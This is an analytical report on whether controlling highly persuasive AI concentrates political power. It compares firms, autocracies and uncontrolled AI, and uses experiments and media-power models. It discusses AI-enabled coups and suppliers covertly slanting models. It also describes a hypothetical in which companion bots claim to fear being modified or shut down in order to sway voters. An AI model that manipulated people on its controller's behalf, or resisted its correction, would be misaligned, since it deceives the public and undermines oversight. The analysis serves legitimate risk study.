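# Does control of highly persuasive AI concentrate political power? Private firms, autocratic states and no single controller compared

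## Persuasion, political power and what it means to control an AI

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Today this mostly means chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to generate text from vast amounts of existing text. Because politics depends heavily on persuasion, many writers argue that an AI more persuasive than any human would give whoever controls it unprecedented political influence.

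That follows only if the AI can change minds, its messages reach enough people to alter a political outcome, and the resulting power goes to a particular party rather than cancelling out among rivals. Some of these conditions can easily hold without the others. A chatbot might persuade nearly everyone who discusses immigration with it but still change no election, because few voters have such discussions. It might also move millions of votes, but half in each direction, so that neither side gains.

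### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do through communication, whether honest or dishonest, without force or payment. This definition is narrower than some and broader than others. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes that some scholars count force and threats as persuasion, while others reserve the word for appeals to reason. The paper treats persuasion, coercion and exploitation as separate forms of influence, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation exploits biases in people's thinking or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decisions. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs, but a person can also manipulate without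 deceiving, for instance by appealing to someone's guilt.

The definition of persuasion includes manipulation because the two are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and also shames the client about their body. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, adds the case of someone who states only true facts but picks them to suit one side. The distinction matters a great deal for judging harm, which is why *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) sets out to measure manipulation separately. It matters less for the question of power, because a government can win a referendum with accurate statistics as well as with manipulation.

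Coercion and payment change people's incentives instead of their opinions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how AI agents influence one another, defines coercion as threatening and imposing costs. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) likewise doesn't count it as persuasion when people do well-paid work for an AI, or obey one because a robot is pointing a gun at them. He does count the skill of choosing a blackmail victim, the demand and the wording, so his notion of persuasive ability is slightly wider than the one above.

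Chatbots sometimes persuade people of things their makers never intended, so *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of persuasion. In 2022, for example, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to check the language model LaMDA for discriminatory language, came to believe that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of this.

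### How good is superhuman?

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers, which he calls crude. The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the best human, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, or Bill Clinton talking politics in person. The highest is superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than theirs in several important ways.

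In October 2026 Linch placed AI between the first tier and the second, with moderate confidence. That is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, since Hackenburg, Margetts, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. Linch accepts the result for the short conversations tested, but he gives more weight to AI's limited visible use outside the laboratory. He reasons that sales teams and diplomats would rely on AI far more visibly if it matched professional persuaders across the board.

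Part of the gap comes from the breadth of his definition, which includes building trust over months, inventing ideologies and changing what people think other people think. A system could beat every human at a ten-minute argument and still be mediocre at all of these. Superhuman persuasion here means persuasion clearly better than that of the most skilled humans, and a study of one kind of conversation is evidence of it only for that kind.

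The tiers also leave out audience size. Linch treats the number of people who talk to an AI as separate from its ability, much as a person's wealth is separate from their intelligence. But political influence depends on both, so a mediocre persuader with a hundred million listeners may well matter more than a brilliant one with a thousand.

### Political power and its concentration

Political power is the ability to determine or block collective decisions, such as who holds office, what the law says, and whether a country goes to war. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", which is what someone is able to bring about, from "power over", which is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Alice can gain power over Bob by helping or hurting him, by changing the options open to him, or, as in persuasion, by changing what he believes and wants.

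Lazar adds that very weak influence over each of many people can add up to strong influence over the group. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who can shift each voter's probability of choosing a candidate by a fraction of a per cent may be able to decide the result.

Power becomes more concentrated when major political decisions require the agreement of fewer people. For example, a president who needed parliament's agreement concentrates power by finding a way to govern without it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. Much of its argument concerns labour. A leader who needs as many workers as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, has to convince them that the project is at least acceptable, whereas a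 leader with an AI workforce does not.

Persuasion is a less obvious case because it makes agreement easier to get without removing the need for it. A ruler who can persuade the whole electorate still formally needs a majority. But voters whose consent one party can produce whenever it likes no longer constrain that party, so it makes sense to stop counting them among the people whose agreement it needs. Ordinary political success falls well short of this. A party that uses argument to raise its vote share from 48% to 52% has gained power without concentrating it, because at the next election it still has to win over just as many people who could say no.

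### Who controls a chatbot

The controller of an AI is the person or organization that can decide what it argues for and to whom. Control of a chatbot is divided among several layers, often held by different people or organizations.

The deepest layer of control over an AI is training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its maker gives it further training, called post-training, which shapes how it behaves, including which subjects it avoids and how it handles contested ones. The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a supplier gives the chatbot and that users do not normally see. Often a second company builds a product on the model and adds its own instructions. The user's requests are the last layer.

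OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks these layers. At the top are root rules, which come only from the document and its detailed policies and which nothing can override. Next come system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from developers (OpenAI's customers who build products), then those from end users. When instructions conflict, the higher level wins. The document notes that end users may not know that the messages above theirs exist. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, similarly ranks itself, then the "operators" who build on its models, then end users. A critique in Lawfare objects that this arrangement leaves ultimate authority with the company.

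Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" in which a chatbot's answer can reflect instructions from several parties, none of which can fully see the others' rules. End users have the least visibility and control. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) observes that they can adjust style settings and personas but cannot inspect or change the layers above.

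A state with power over the firm can use a law or an order to reach any layer the firm controls. Democracies use such powers too. Neumann and colleagues examine a US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which treat system-level instructions as something for public authorities to govern. Autocracies differ in how little room they leave the firm to refuse, sue or tell the public.

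An invented case shows how the layers can belong to different parties. A firm called Northlight trains a model in one country. In another country, the phone company Belmar licenses the model and offers it to every subscriber as a free assistant. Belmar has invested in a planned port and has given the assistant standing instructions to speak well of it. The government, which issues Belmar's operating licence, orders Belmar to keep the assistant silent about a dock strike. A subscriber asks the assistant to explain in three sentences what the port would do for her town.

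She chose the question and the length. Belmar chose which side the assistant takes on the port, and the government chose to leave out the strike, so each is the controller on that topic. Northlight could have trained the model to stay neutral on local politics, but it may never have heard of the port. Northlight is the supplier, the party that builds and runs the AI, and Belmar is the user, the party that directs it at an audience. This report uses "end user" for the subscriber, whom the software industry would call the user. Either the supplier or the user may gain power.

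Controlling a layer does not guarantee that the model will do what the controller wants. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve, with some studies reporting that models fail to follow them. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match its Model Spec. The company has also promised to limit its own use of system messages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits it never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This constrains OpenAI if it keeps the promise, but the company is still able to use system messages this way, and the promise does not bind a customer in Belmar's position.

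### Three kinds of controller

The argument about persuasive AI changes depending on who is at the top of these layers. In the first case, a private firm controls the AI, and its owners or managers decide what the chatbot argues for, under laws that leave that choice to them. In the second, an autocratic state controls it, either because the state owns the developer or because it can dictate to a nominally private one.

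The remaining case, no single controller, has two meanings that are easily confused. There may be many rival controllers, each with a persuasive AI and a different aim, who can at least answer each other. Or there may be an AI that no human directs, whose influence comes from dispositions nobody chose. If such an AI were very widely used, it might still push everyone in the same direction.

By Lazar's test, an AI holds power in its own right when it can substantially affect people, it could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude exercise power over the people who talk to them. That is debatable on subjects where the model follows a rule the company wrote, since the power there looks like the company's. It is more plausible on the many subjects where nobody has instructed the model.

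### How to read the experiments

Experiments on persuasion usually report a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in responses between people who received a message and a comparison group. Suppose participants rate their agreement with a rent cap from 0 to 100. If the comparison group averages 50 and the people who talked to a chatbot average 58, the effect is 8 points. For a yes-or-no question, the effect is the difference in shares, so 44% in favour against 40% is an effect of 4 percentage points, which sounds larger when described as a 10% increase.

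The average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI models with campaign advertisements, which is a harder test than comparing them with no message.

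A message's effect on an election result also depends on how many people encounter it, how often and for how long. If a conversation with a chatbot raises one candidate's share in a two-candidate race by 3 percentage points among the people who have it, and a tenth of voters have it, her overall share rises by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. Her lead rises by 0.6 points because her opponent also loses 0.3. This calculation assumes that real voters respond as the participants in the study did.

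Results from survey experiments may not hold outside the study. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to a message or conversation, and then question them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, so the method is good at showing that the message caused the difference in their answers. But the experiment also guarantees attention. Linch reports that in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each persuader had 8 to 15 minutes with a participant on a set topic, and few voters would give a stranger that long.

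A field experiment also uses random assignment, but it studies people during their ordinary use of a product or medium. For example, a campaign might text a random half of its voter list and compare the two halves' turnout. Recipients may delete the text or hear the opposite case an hour later, and the measured effect includes this, so the experiment gives some evidence about reach as well as persuasion. Neither method can show who ends up with the power, since no researcher can randomly give one government control of an AI and withhold it from another.

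## The argument that persuasive AI concentrates power, and how it changes with the controller

The claim that control of persuasive AI concentrates power begins as an argument, and most writers leave some of its steps unstated. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. Political power rests on other people's consent or cooperation.
2. Persuasion can produce consent and cooperation.
3. AI makes persuasion better, cheaper and more personal.
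4. Only a few parties control the best AI.
5. Rival persuaders and audiences cannot offset the advantage.

If all five premises hold, power concentrates in those few parties. Premises 1 to 3 show only that persuasive AI is politically useful. Someone who accepts them can still expect the benefits to spread widely, unless they also accept premises 4 and 5.

Premise 1 applies even to dictators, who need soldiers to obey and officials to collect taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that economies and states have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. They expect this to change as machines take over the work, so premise 1 may not stay true. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group that controlled superhuman AI might be able to stage a coup. Persuasion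 matters most while AI persuades very well but cannot yet replace the people whose cooperation rulers need.

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". His one-sentence post gave no reasons, but writers on AI risk still quote it, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) does. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, mentions new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. If it doesn't, the gap Altman predicted between superhuman persuasion and superhuman general intelligence could be short.

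For premise 2, Burtell and Woodside give the example of the divine right of kings. The idea that God had appointed them helped kings rule without answering to parliaments or the Pope. But persuaders don't always get what they want. Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, and its readers demanded safer food instead.

Burtell and Woodside also give several reasons to accept premise 3. A chatbot can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, while a human would need a team of speechwriters to do the same. It doesn't tire, has no reputation to protect, and can draw on what worked with other people. Burtell and Woodside list handicaps too. A chatbot has no body language or first-hand experience, and people may distrust it if they distrust the company or government behind it. This distrust depends on the controller, so two parties with the same AI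 might not be equally persuasive.

### An early version and its odds

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, set out much of this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), drawing heavily on ideas from another researcher, Carl Shulman. She thinks that people probably exaggerate the effects of social media, and that nobody has found an easy way to influence people on a large scale. But she worries about how much time AI could spend with people. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do, but each of them can talk to only a few people. An AI could keep millions of people company at once, so it might have a very large effect even if it were no better than a human in any given conversation.

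She describes three systems that would count as dangerous:

- **A highly competent persuader.** People know in advance that it is an AI, that it may be lying and that it can fake video. They talk to it for as long as they like, and about half of them then trust it above other sources for the next few days.
- **A companion bot.** After some months of free use, about half of the people who have one are emotionally attached to it. It affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and someone else chooses the opinions.
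- **An assistant bot.** It is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of its users trust it over their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news.

Barnes put the probability at 15% that the highly competent persuader would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She put the same probability for each bot at 30%. She called the numbers "very made-up", and they don't include the chance that anyone would build the system or that the result would be a disaster.

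At $20 an hour, the $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations after which people report what they think. This answers one practical objection to premise 3, that good training data on persuasion would cost too much because it needs real people. Barnes concedes that these reports partly measure the wrong thing. Opinions stated right after a chat may not last, and some political beliefs are mostly a way of showing loyalty to a group. Such beliefs are easier to change but affect behaviour less, which is a problem for premise 2.

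Her account of the consequences is about ideologies, such as religions and political movements, which already compete for followers. Those that recruit hardest and keep their members tend to grow. They lose ground when members drift away, children don't absorb their parents' beliefs, or doctrines turn out to be false. Persuasive AI would weaken all these limits, so an ideology's success would depend more on how hard its backers pushed it and less on whether it was true. In the extreme, she expects stable authoritarianism, or isolated ideological groups that can barely cooperate.

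She also argues for premise 5. There is probably a "point of no return" after which the controllers of persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify which AIs are truthful. But if most people already relied on trustworthy AI to filter what they read, the filters would protect them. So whether audiences can offset persuasive AI may depend on whether persuasive AI or trustworthy filters spread first.

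Even so, Barnes judged the threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as ordinary alignment failure, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend and takes power for itself. The two overlap, so the ratio depends on how one counts. She thought one could also say that a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion.

A commenter on Barnes's essay objects that her examples are too exotic. The commenter imagines that AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of propaganda. If an hour a week of partisan content used to move a person 2 percentile points along the political spectrum, it would now move them 4. In this scenario, journalists, speechwriters and censors have better tools, but nobody befriends a chatbot. The numbers are made up, but I think the commenter is right that premise 3 doesn't require AI to be a brilliant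 conversationalist.

### Better access, or a say in what the model will argue

Premise 4 is ambiguous because a party can control the best AI by using it or by building it. Burtell and Woodside mostly discuss use. They expect persuasive power to depend on expertise, money, personal data and regulation. Expertise matters most if nobody sells persuasion tools, but if someone does, a campaign may need only money. Personal data helps whoever holds it. Regulation can change who has the advantage, since a ban on commercial use could leave persuasive AI to states and criminals.

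Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of control in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports the contests against canvassers and debaters. In the first, the users with the best access gain power. These are likely to be large companies, political campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on influencing people and could now replace their professional persuaders in text campaigns rather than just assist them. In the second, suppliers gain power because they decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. This can happen even if every user has the same access.

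The supplier route is easy to miss. Suppose both campaigns in a referendum on Belmar's port use Northlight's model, with equal budgets, to talk to the same fifth of the voters. If the model can move the vote among them by 6 percentage points in either direction, the campaigns cancel out. But if Northlight has trained the model to argue a little less well against the port, so that it moves the vote by only 4 points that way, the pro-port side gains 6 − 4 = 2 points among these voters and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points overall.

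This would decide only a very close vote, and it assumes that the two effects simply add together. But neither campaign is likely to notice the small advantage, and Northlight could have it in every contest where both sides use its model.

Remedies for one route to concentrated power may do little about the other. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. This would help with unequal access, but the supplier would still choose what the model argues for. She also suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and having a third party check that they do. This addresses the supplier's control more directly, though a law-abiding model could still favour one lawful side of a referendum.

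Competition also limits suppliers, because a campaign that gets poor service from one model can try another. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. She worries that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability. Everyone else might then have to rely on the leader's AI for protection against that same AI.

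Hackenburg and colleagues also describe two effects that work against concentration. One is that if skilled persuasion becomes cheap, small charities and grassroots activists can compete with richer opponents. This counts against premise 4, at least for users. The effect depends on the price and on whether activists can get anyone to listen.

The other effect is that AI persuasion might leave citizens better informed, because it seems to work by giving people a lot of information. Well-informed citizens should be harder to lead, which would weaken premise 5. However, people in the experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If audiences can't screen out falsehoods, the benefit depends on whether those who build and deploy the model make it accurate, and they are the parties whose power is in question. The benefit also depends on what the AI replaces, since much political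 campaigning is already misleading.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because safety depends largely on whether people can contest decisions and hold the powerful to account. That seems right to me, and it is a reason to look at the controllers separately.

### The premises for each controller

A private firm mainly wants profit, and pushing voters towards one party could drive away customers who support the other. It has a stronger motive to influence politics when politicians threaten the firm itself. Barnes imagines a pessimistic scenario in which companies respond to proposed regulation with companion bots that say they are afraid of being modified or shut down. The largest firms already have the reach to influence voters, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every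 week, sometimes about politics.

A firm lacks a state's power to arrest critics or close newspapers, and its own government can regulate it, sue it or take it over. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Company leaders account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a firm becoming too powerful and stop it. These estimates cover every means of gaining power, not just persuasion.

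Persuasion could weaken this check because a democratic government's will to restrain a firm depends on voters. A firm that can't defeat the state might still persuade voters that it doesn't need restraining. On the other hand, Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks it more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The concern would then be how the state uses persuasive AI.

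An autocratic state has a stronger motive than a firm, because its rulers may lose their freedom if they lose office. It can give orders to every AI supplier and school in the country, and it can make premise 5 true at home by censoring the other side. But it has less to gain from persuasive AI, because a ruler who already has surveillance, police and state television gets a good deal of cooperation without it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces state power to surveillance and automated governance, and corporate power to data and computing.

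Barnes was unsure how well autocracies would use persuasive AI. In her pessimistic scenario, the state plays companies off against each other until they build AI companions that teach the approved ideology, and it runs years-long studies on which kinds of AI tutoring make people less likely to protest. In her milder central scenario, the state struggles to get such research out of companies, so it filters information and has chatbots nudge people on minor topics. In her optimistic scenario, people laugh at the AI celebrity the state creates to praise the party.

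Voters can't remove an autocrat, but generals and senior officials sometimes can, so persuasive AI may need to sway very few people to affect who rules. Linch gives the example of convincing each general that all the others support a coup, which becomes true if they all believe it. A ruler could use the same method to convince potential plotters that no one else would join them.

Power in an autocracy is already concentrated, so persuasive AI is more likely to keep it that way than to concentrate it further. This is why 80,000 Hours lists persuasion among the technologies that could entrench authoritarian leaders. Power could still become more concentrated if the ruler no longer had to bargain with the army or the party. Abroad, the state can't censor its opponents and is one persuader among many, so premise 5 is much weaker there.

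With many rival controllers, premise 4 is false and premise 5 is doubtful, because each can answer the others. The argument fails unless one rival pulls ahead or people hear only one side. Rivals also limit each other without an outside enforcer, whereas limiting a firm or an autocrat requires someone able to stop them.

If nobody directs the AI, no person gains power from it, so the argument's conclusion is false as stated, but people can still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen gradually, without anyone seeking power, as institutions come to rely on machines. Burtell and Woodside suggest that AI might lead people towards beliefs that make them more predictable or profitable as consumers, simply because companies' incentives reward this. People would have no controller to vote out or sue, and perhaps nobody would have a clear reason to notice the loss.

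### Are people hard to persuade?

According to several objections to premise 3, AI is becoming cheap and widespread but can't be much better at persuasion than people are.

One reason to doubt that AI could be highly persuasive is that our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being manipulated, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to exploit the human mind. Barnes accepts this argument for short interactions with people we have no reason to trust. She notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and that MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, had little success (though she suspects it was badly run).

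I find this convincing against the idea of an AI that can talk anyone into anything in five minutes. It is less convincing about long relationships, because people also evolved to trust those who are reliably useful to them. Barnes points out that an AI need not change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people trust it more than other sources and come back before the effect wears off. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and argues that trusting the AI will be in people's interest, because most of what it tells them will be correct and helpful, though they will have difficulty noticing the part that isn't.

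Another objection is that no human has clearly shown extraordinary political talent. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, usually in circumstances that suited them, and nobody has done it in one political system after another. In chess, by contrast, a few players beat everyone else year after year, so there is a lot of skill to acquire. Politics is noisy and opponents adapt, so perhaps the best possible politician would not be much better than the best existing one.

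*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that extraordinary talent isn't necessary to gain power. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait for an opportunity too. It could also support many human proxies at once and drop the ones who made no progress. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

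Attempts in the same country wouldn't be independent, though, because they face the same police and the same voters, and people become more suspicious after the first few. The essay describes a friend's view that there is a nearly efficient market for power, in which society notices new tricks and pushes back. This is an objection to premise 5, and the essay answers that political geniuses have still beaten this market in times of crisis. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because most people with Lenin's ambitions failed and were forgotten. But the essay is right that a small advantage can be enough, because in a close election the slightly better campaign wins the whole office.

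Another doubt is whether people will pay attention to persuasive AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign outside studies of the effects that experiments suggest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks turning persuasive ability into real influence may be the harder part. If people ignore the messages, audiences do offset the advantage, contrary to premise 5.

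Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that platforms control who can contact whom, and that exposure can matter more than persuasive skill. But if exposure matters more, an outsider with an excellent model gains little, while a firm that owns a popular chatbot, or a state that controls the platforms, already has the exposure that outsiders lack.

### Persuasion without manipulation

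Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that was extremely good at finding actions that benefit both its controller and the person it is persuading would be extremely persuasive, even if it never lied. This argument does not depend on how gullible people are. Honest persuasion sets a minimum for how persuasive AI can be, and Binder thinks that for a sufficiently intelligent AI this minimum is itself superhuman.

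He compares the persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps the difference between the buying and selling prices. Buyers and sellers accept this because they don't have to wait for each other. A persuader in the middle of a network can do the same with favours. Even if they have nothing you want, they may know someone who does, and can arrange the exchange and take a share of the benefit.

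Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s. The job had little formal power, and both of his predecessors had lost their seats. Many senators sat on committees they didn't much want, because seniority largely decided the assignments. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap. He also kept track of who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass, and who only needed to be seen voting for it. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson, but they dealt with him because he had what they wanted. His success is also partial evidence against the claim that nobody has extraordinary political talent.

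Johnson's method was only partly persuasion in the sense used here. He knew what each senator wanted and showed him that a deal would get it, which is persuasion, and an AI could do this for millions of people. Offering a committee seat is closer to a trade, and an AI with nothing to offer could not do that. The argument is strongest for controllers that already have things to offer, such as a government with jobs and permits, or a firm whose products people depend on.

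Binder's more important point is that everyone can gain from their own deal and still end up worse off. Suppose 10,000 people are each offered a deal worth 10 to them, and each deal makes the AI's controller slightly more powerful, which leaves all 10,000 worse off by 0.01. Anyone who refuses gives up 10 to avoid a loss of 0.01, so everybody accepts. Each person then gains 10 and loses 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Teaching people to spot manipulation wouldn't help, because nobody has manipulated them. They would have to refuse together, for instance by passing a law.

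Competition might help, because rival market makers have to accept smaller margins, and rival AIs might likewise have to offer people better terms. People could also have their own AI compare offers and negotiate for them. Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that finds slightly better trades gains money and influence that help it find more, and a small lead could grow until one AI has most of the business. He doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen. Johnson's colleagues had chosen him as leader and could have chosen someone else, so an AI broker's power would depend a good deal on whether people could still leave it once they relied on it.

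## Mathematical models of who gains from control over information

Binder's worry that a small lead might grow and the hope that rivals will check each other both depend on quantities that are hard to reason about in words, such as how much attention voters give to one source or what it costs a government to silence one. Economists have modeled these quantities, mostly with newspapers and television in mind, but the reasoning applies to anyone who can decide what an audience hears. The models can't prove anything about AI, but they show which assumptions a conclusion needs.

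### A firm with a share of voters' attention

*Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines the power of a media organization as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would after unbiased reporting. Prat wanted an upper limit on this power, so nearly all his assumptions are worst-case. The owner cares only about getting candidate A elected, not about profit or reputation, and can leave out any news that favours the rival, candidate B. Voters are naive, meaning they take the news at face value, and they don't switch sources when theirs becomes biased. The other sources keep reporting fairly instead of campaigning for B.

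Power then depends on the organization's attention share, a, which is the average share of attention it gets across all voters. A voter with only one news source gives that source a share of 1, a voter with two gives each of them 1/2, and so on. Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, give an example in which a television channel and a newspaper each reach a third of voters. The channel is its viewers' only source, so its attention share is 1/3. The newspaper's readers follow two other sources, so its attention share is only 1/9.

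Kennedy and Prat also give a short derivation of the index. Suppose that fair reporting would give B a share s of the vote. The biased organization wins over a fraction a of the electorate, drawn equally from both candidates' supporters, so B's share falls to (1 − a)s. The strongest opponent it can hold to a tie is the one for whom (1 − a)s = 1/2, or

s = 1 / (2(1 − a)).

With fair reporting, B would have led by s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. The organization's power is the largest lead it can wipe out:

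power = 2s − 1 = a / (1 − a).

The television channel has a third of all attention (a = 1/3), which gives it a power of 1/2, so it could turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. The newspaper has a power of 1/8. An organization with half of all attention has a power of 1 and can decide any election.

In the 2015 working-paper version, Prat applied the index to a 2012 Pew Research Center survey of roughly 3,000 Americans on where they got their news. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, that each of the three most powerful companies could have wiped out.

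| Company | All voters naive, a / (1 − a) | All voters naive, worst case | 8.5% of voters naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (Fox News, *Wall Street Journal*) | 22 | 42 | 1.6 |
| Comcast (NBC, MSNBC) | 15 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Time Warner (CNN and others) | 12 | 29 | 0.9 |

The worst case is higher than a / (1 − a) because that formula describes voters who each remember only one news item. Suppose instead that a biased source's audience never suspects bias and remembers many news items, a quarter of them from that source. Most of the news they see favours A unless more than two-thirds of the honest news favours B. Below that threshold, practically all of them vote for A, even though they follow the news closely.

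The last column of the table uses a more realistic assumption about naivety. If only some voters are naive and nobody else can be moved, a has to be multiplied by the naive share. Prat started from an estimate that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote by up to 0.7 percentage points, and calculated that only 8.5% of voters would have to be naive to produce that effect. News Corp would still have had about a 10% chance of being able to swing a presidential election, given how close those elections had been over fifty years. But another estimate that Prat mentions implies that Fox had about six times as much power. The ranking of the companies hardly changes between versions, so the index is much better for comparing companies than for measuring their power.

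For a chatbot, take Belmar's assistant again, and suppose that half the country's voters get news from it. Of all voters, 5% use nothing else, 20% use it along with one other source, and 25% use it along with four others. Its attention share is

a = 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/5 = 0.20,

and its power is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If every voter were naive, Belmar could turn a 62.5–37.5 defeat into a tie. If 10% were naive, its power would be 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02, enough to overturn a result of 51–49.

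An attention share of 20% is high but plausible. Kennedy and Prat used a 2017 online survey of 72,000 people in 36 countries and found that the leading news organization had a share of about 12% in the average country, and that the BBC had 25% in the United Kingdom.

Now suppose the users of Belmar's assistant drop all their other sources. The assistant gains no users, but its attention share rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and its power from 0.25 to 1. A chatbot's number of users is therefore a poor guide to its power. In Kennedy and Prat's data, more Americans got news from Facebook than from News Corp (52% versus 46%), but Facebook had only a little over half of News Corp's attention share, because Facebook's users followed more sources.

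Power also grows faster than attention share, so a supplier that can slant several companies' assistants has more power than those companies' separate powers combined. Suppose Northlight's model runs both Belmar's assistant and another company's, each with a 20% attention share. If Northlight can slant both, its share is 40% and its power is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The two companies' separate powers add up to 0.5.

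A real firm would probably fall well short of these limits, because it could lose customers and because rivals and journalists would respond. The index measures what a firm could do if it cared only about the election, not what it is likely to do.

### A state that has to silence every outlet

Governments can also use private companies' influence by buying their silence. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models this capture in a democracy. An incumbent politician is either good or bad, and if she is bad, the media may obtain proof of it. Any proof reaches all n outlets, which can hide it but can't invent it. An outlet that publishes the proof alone attracts an audience worth V, and if several publish it, they divide V equally. Even one report informs every voter, and the incumbent then loses an office worth r to her.

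She can offer each outlet a payment to stay silent. An outlet that expects the others to accept can refuse, publish alone and earn the whole of V. She therefore has to pay each outlet V, rather than the V/n it would earn if they all published, so silencing all n outlets costs her n × V instead of V.

Payments are also costly to make. Besley and Prat write τ for what it costs her to give an outlet a benefit worth 1. If she has to hide bribes from the courts, τ is high. If the outlet's owner has other businesses that she can favour, τ is low. Their example is the carmaker Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's three top national newspapers until 2003 and could benefit from limits on Asian car imports. Silence costs n × τ × V in total, and it is worth buying only if this is at most r, so capture happens when

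n ≤ r / (τV).

With r = 10, V = 2 and τ = 1, the incumbent can afford to silence five outlets. If there are six, silencing them all would cost 12, and she buys none because a single honest outlet is enough to expose her.

The same reasoning applies to AI suppliers whose chatbots could tell people about the proof. The government pays τV to silence one supplier and another τV for each additional independent supplier. Ten assistants that run on Northlight's model cost no more to silence than one if Northlight can train the model to avoid the subject. The cost also depends on a supplier's other interests. Belmar needs an operating licence, so the government can reward it cheaply, but a foreign firm with no business in the country would be expensive to influence.

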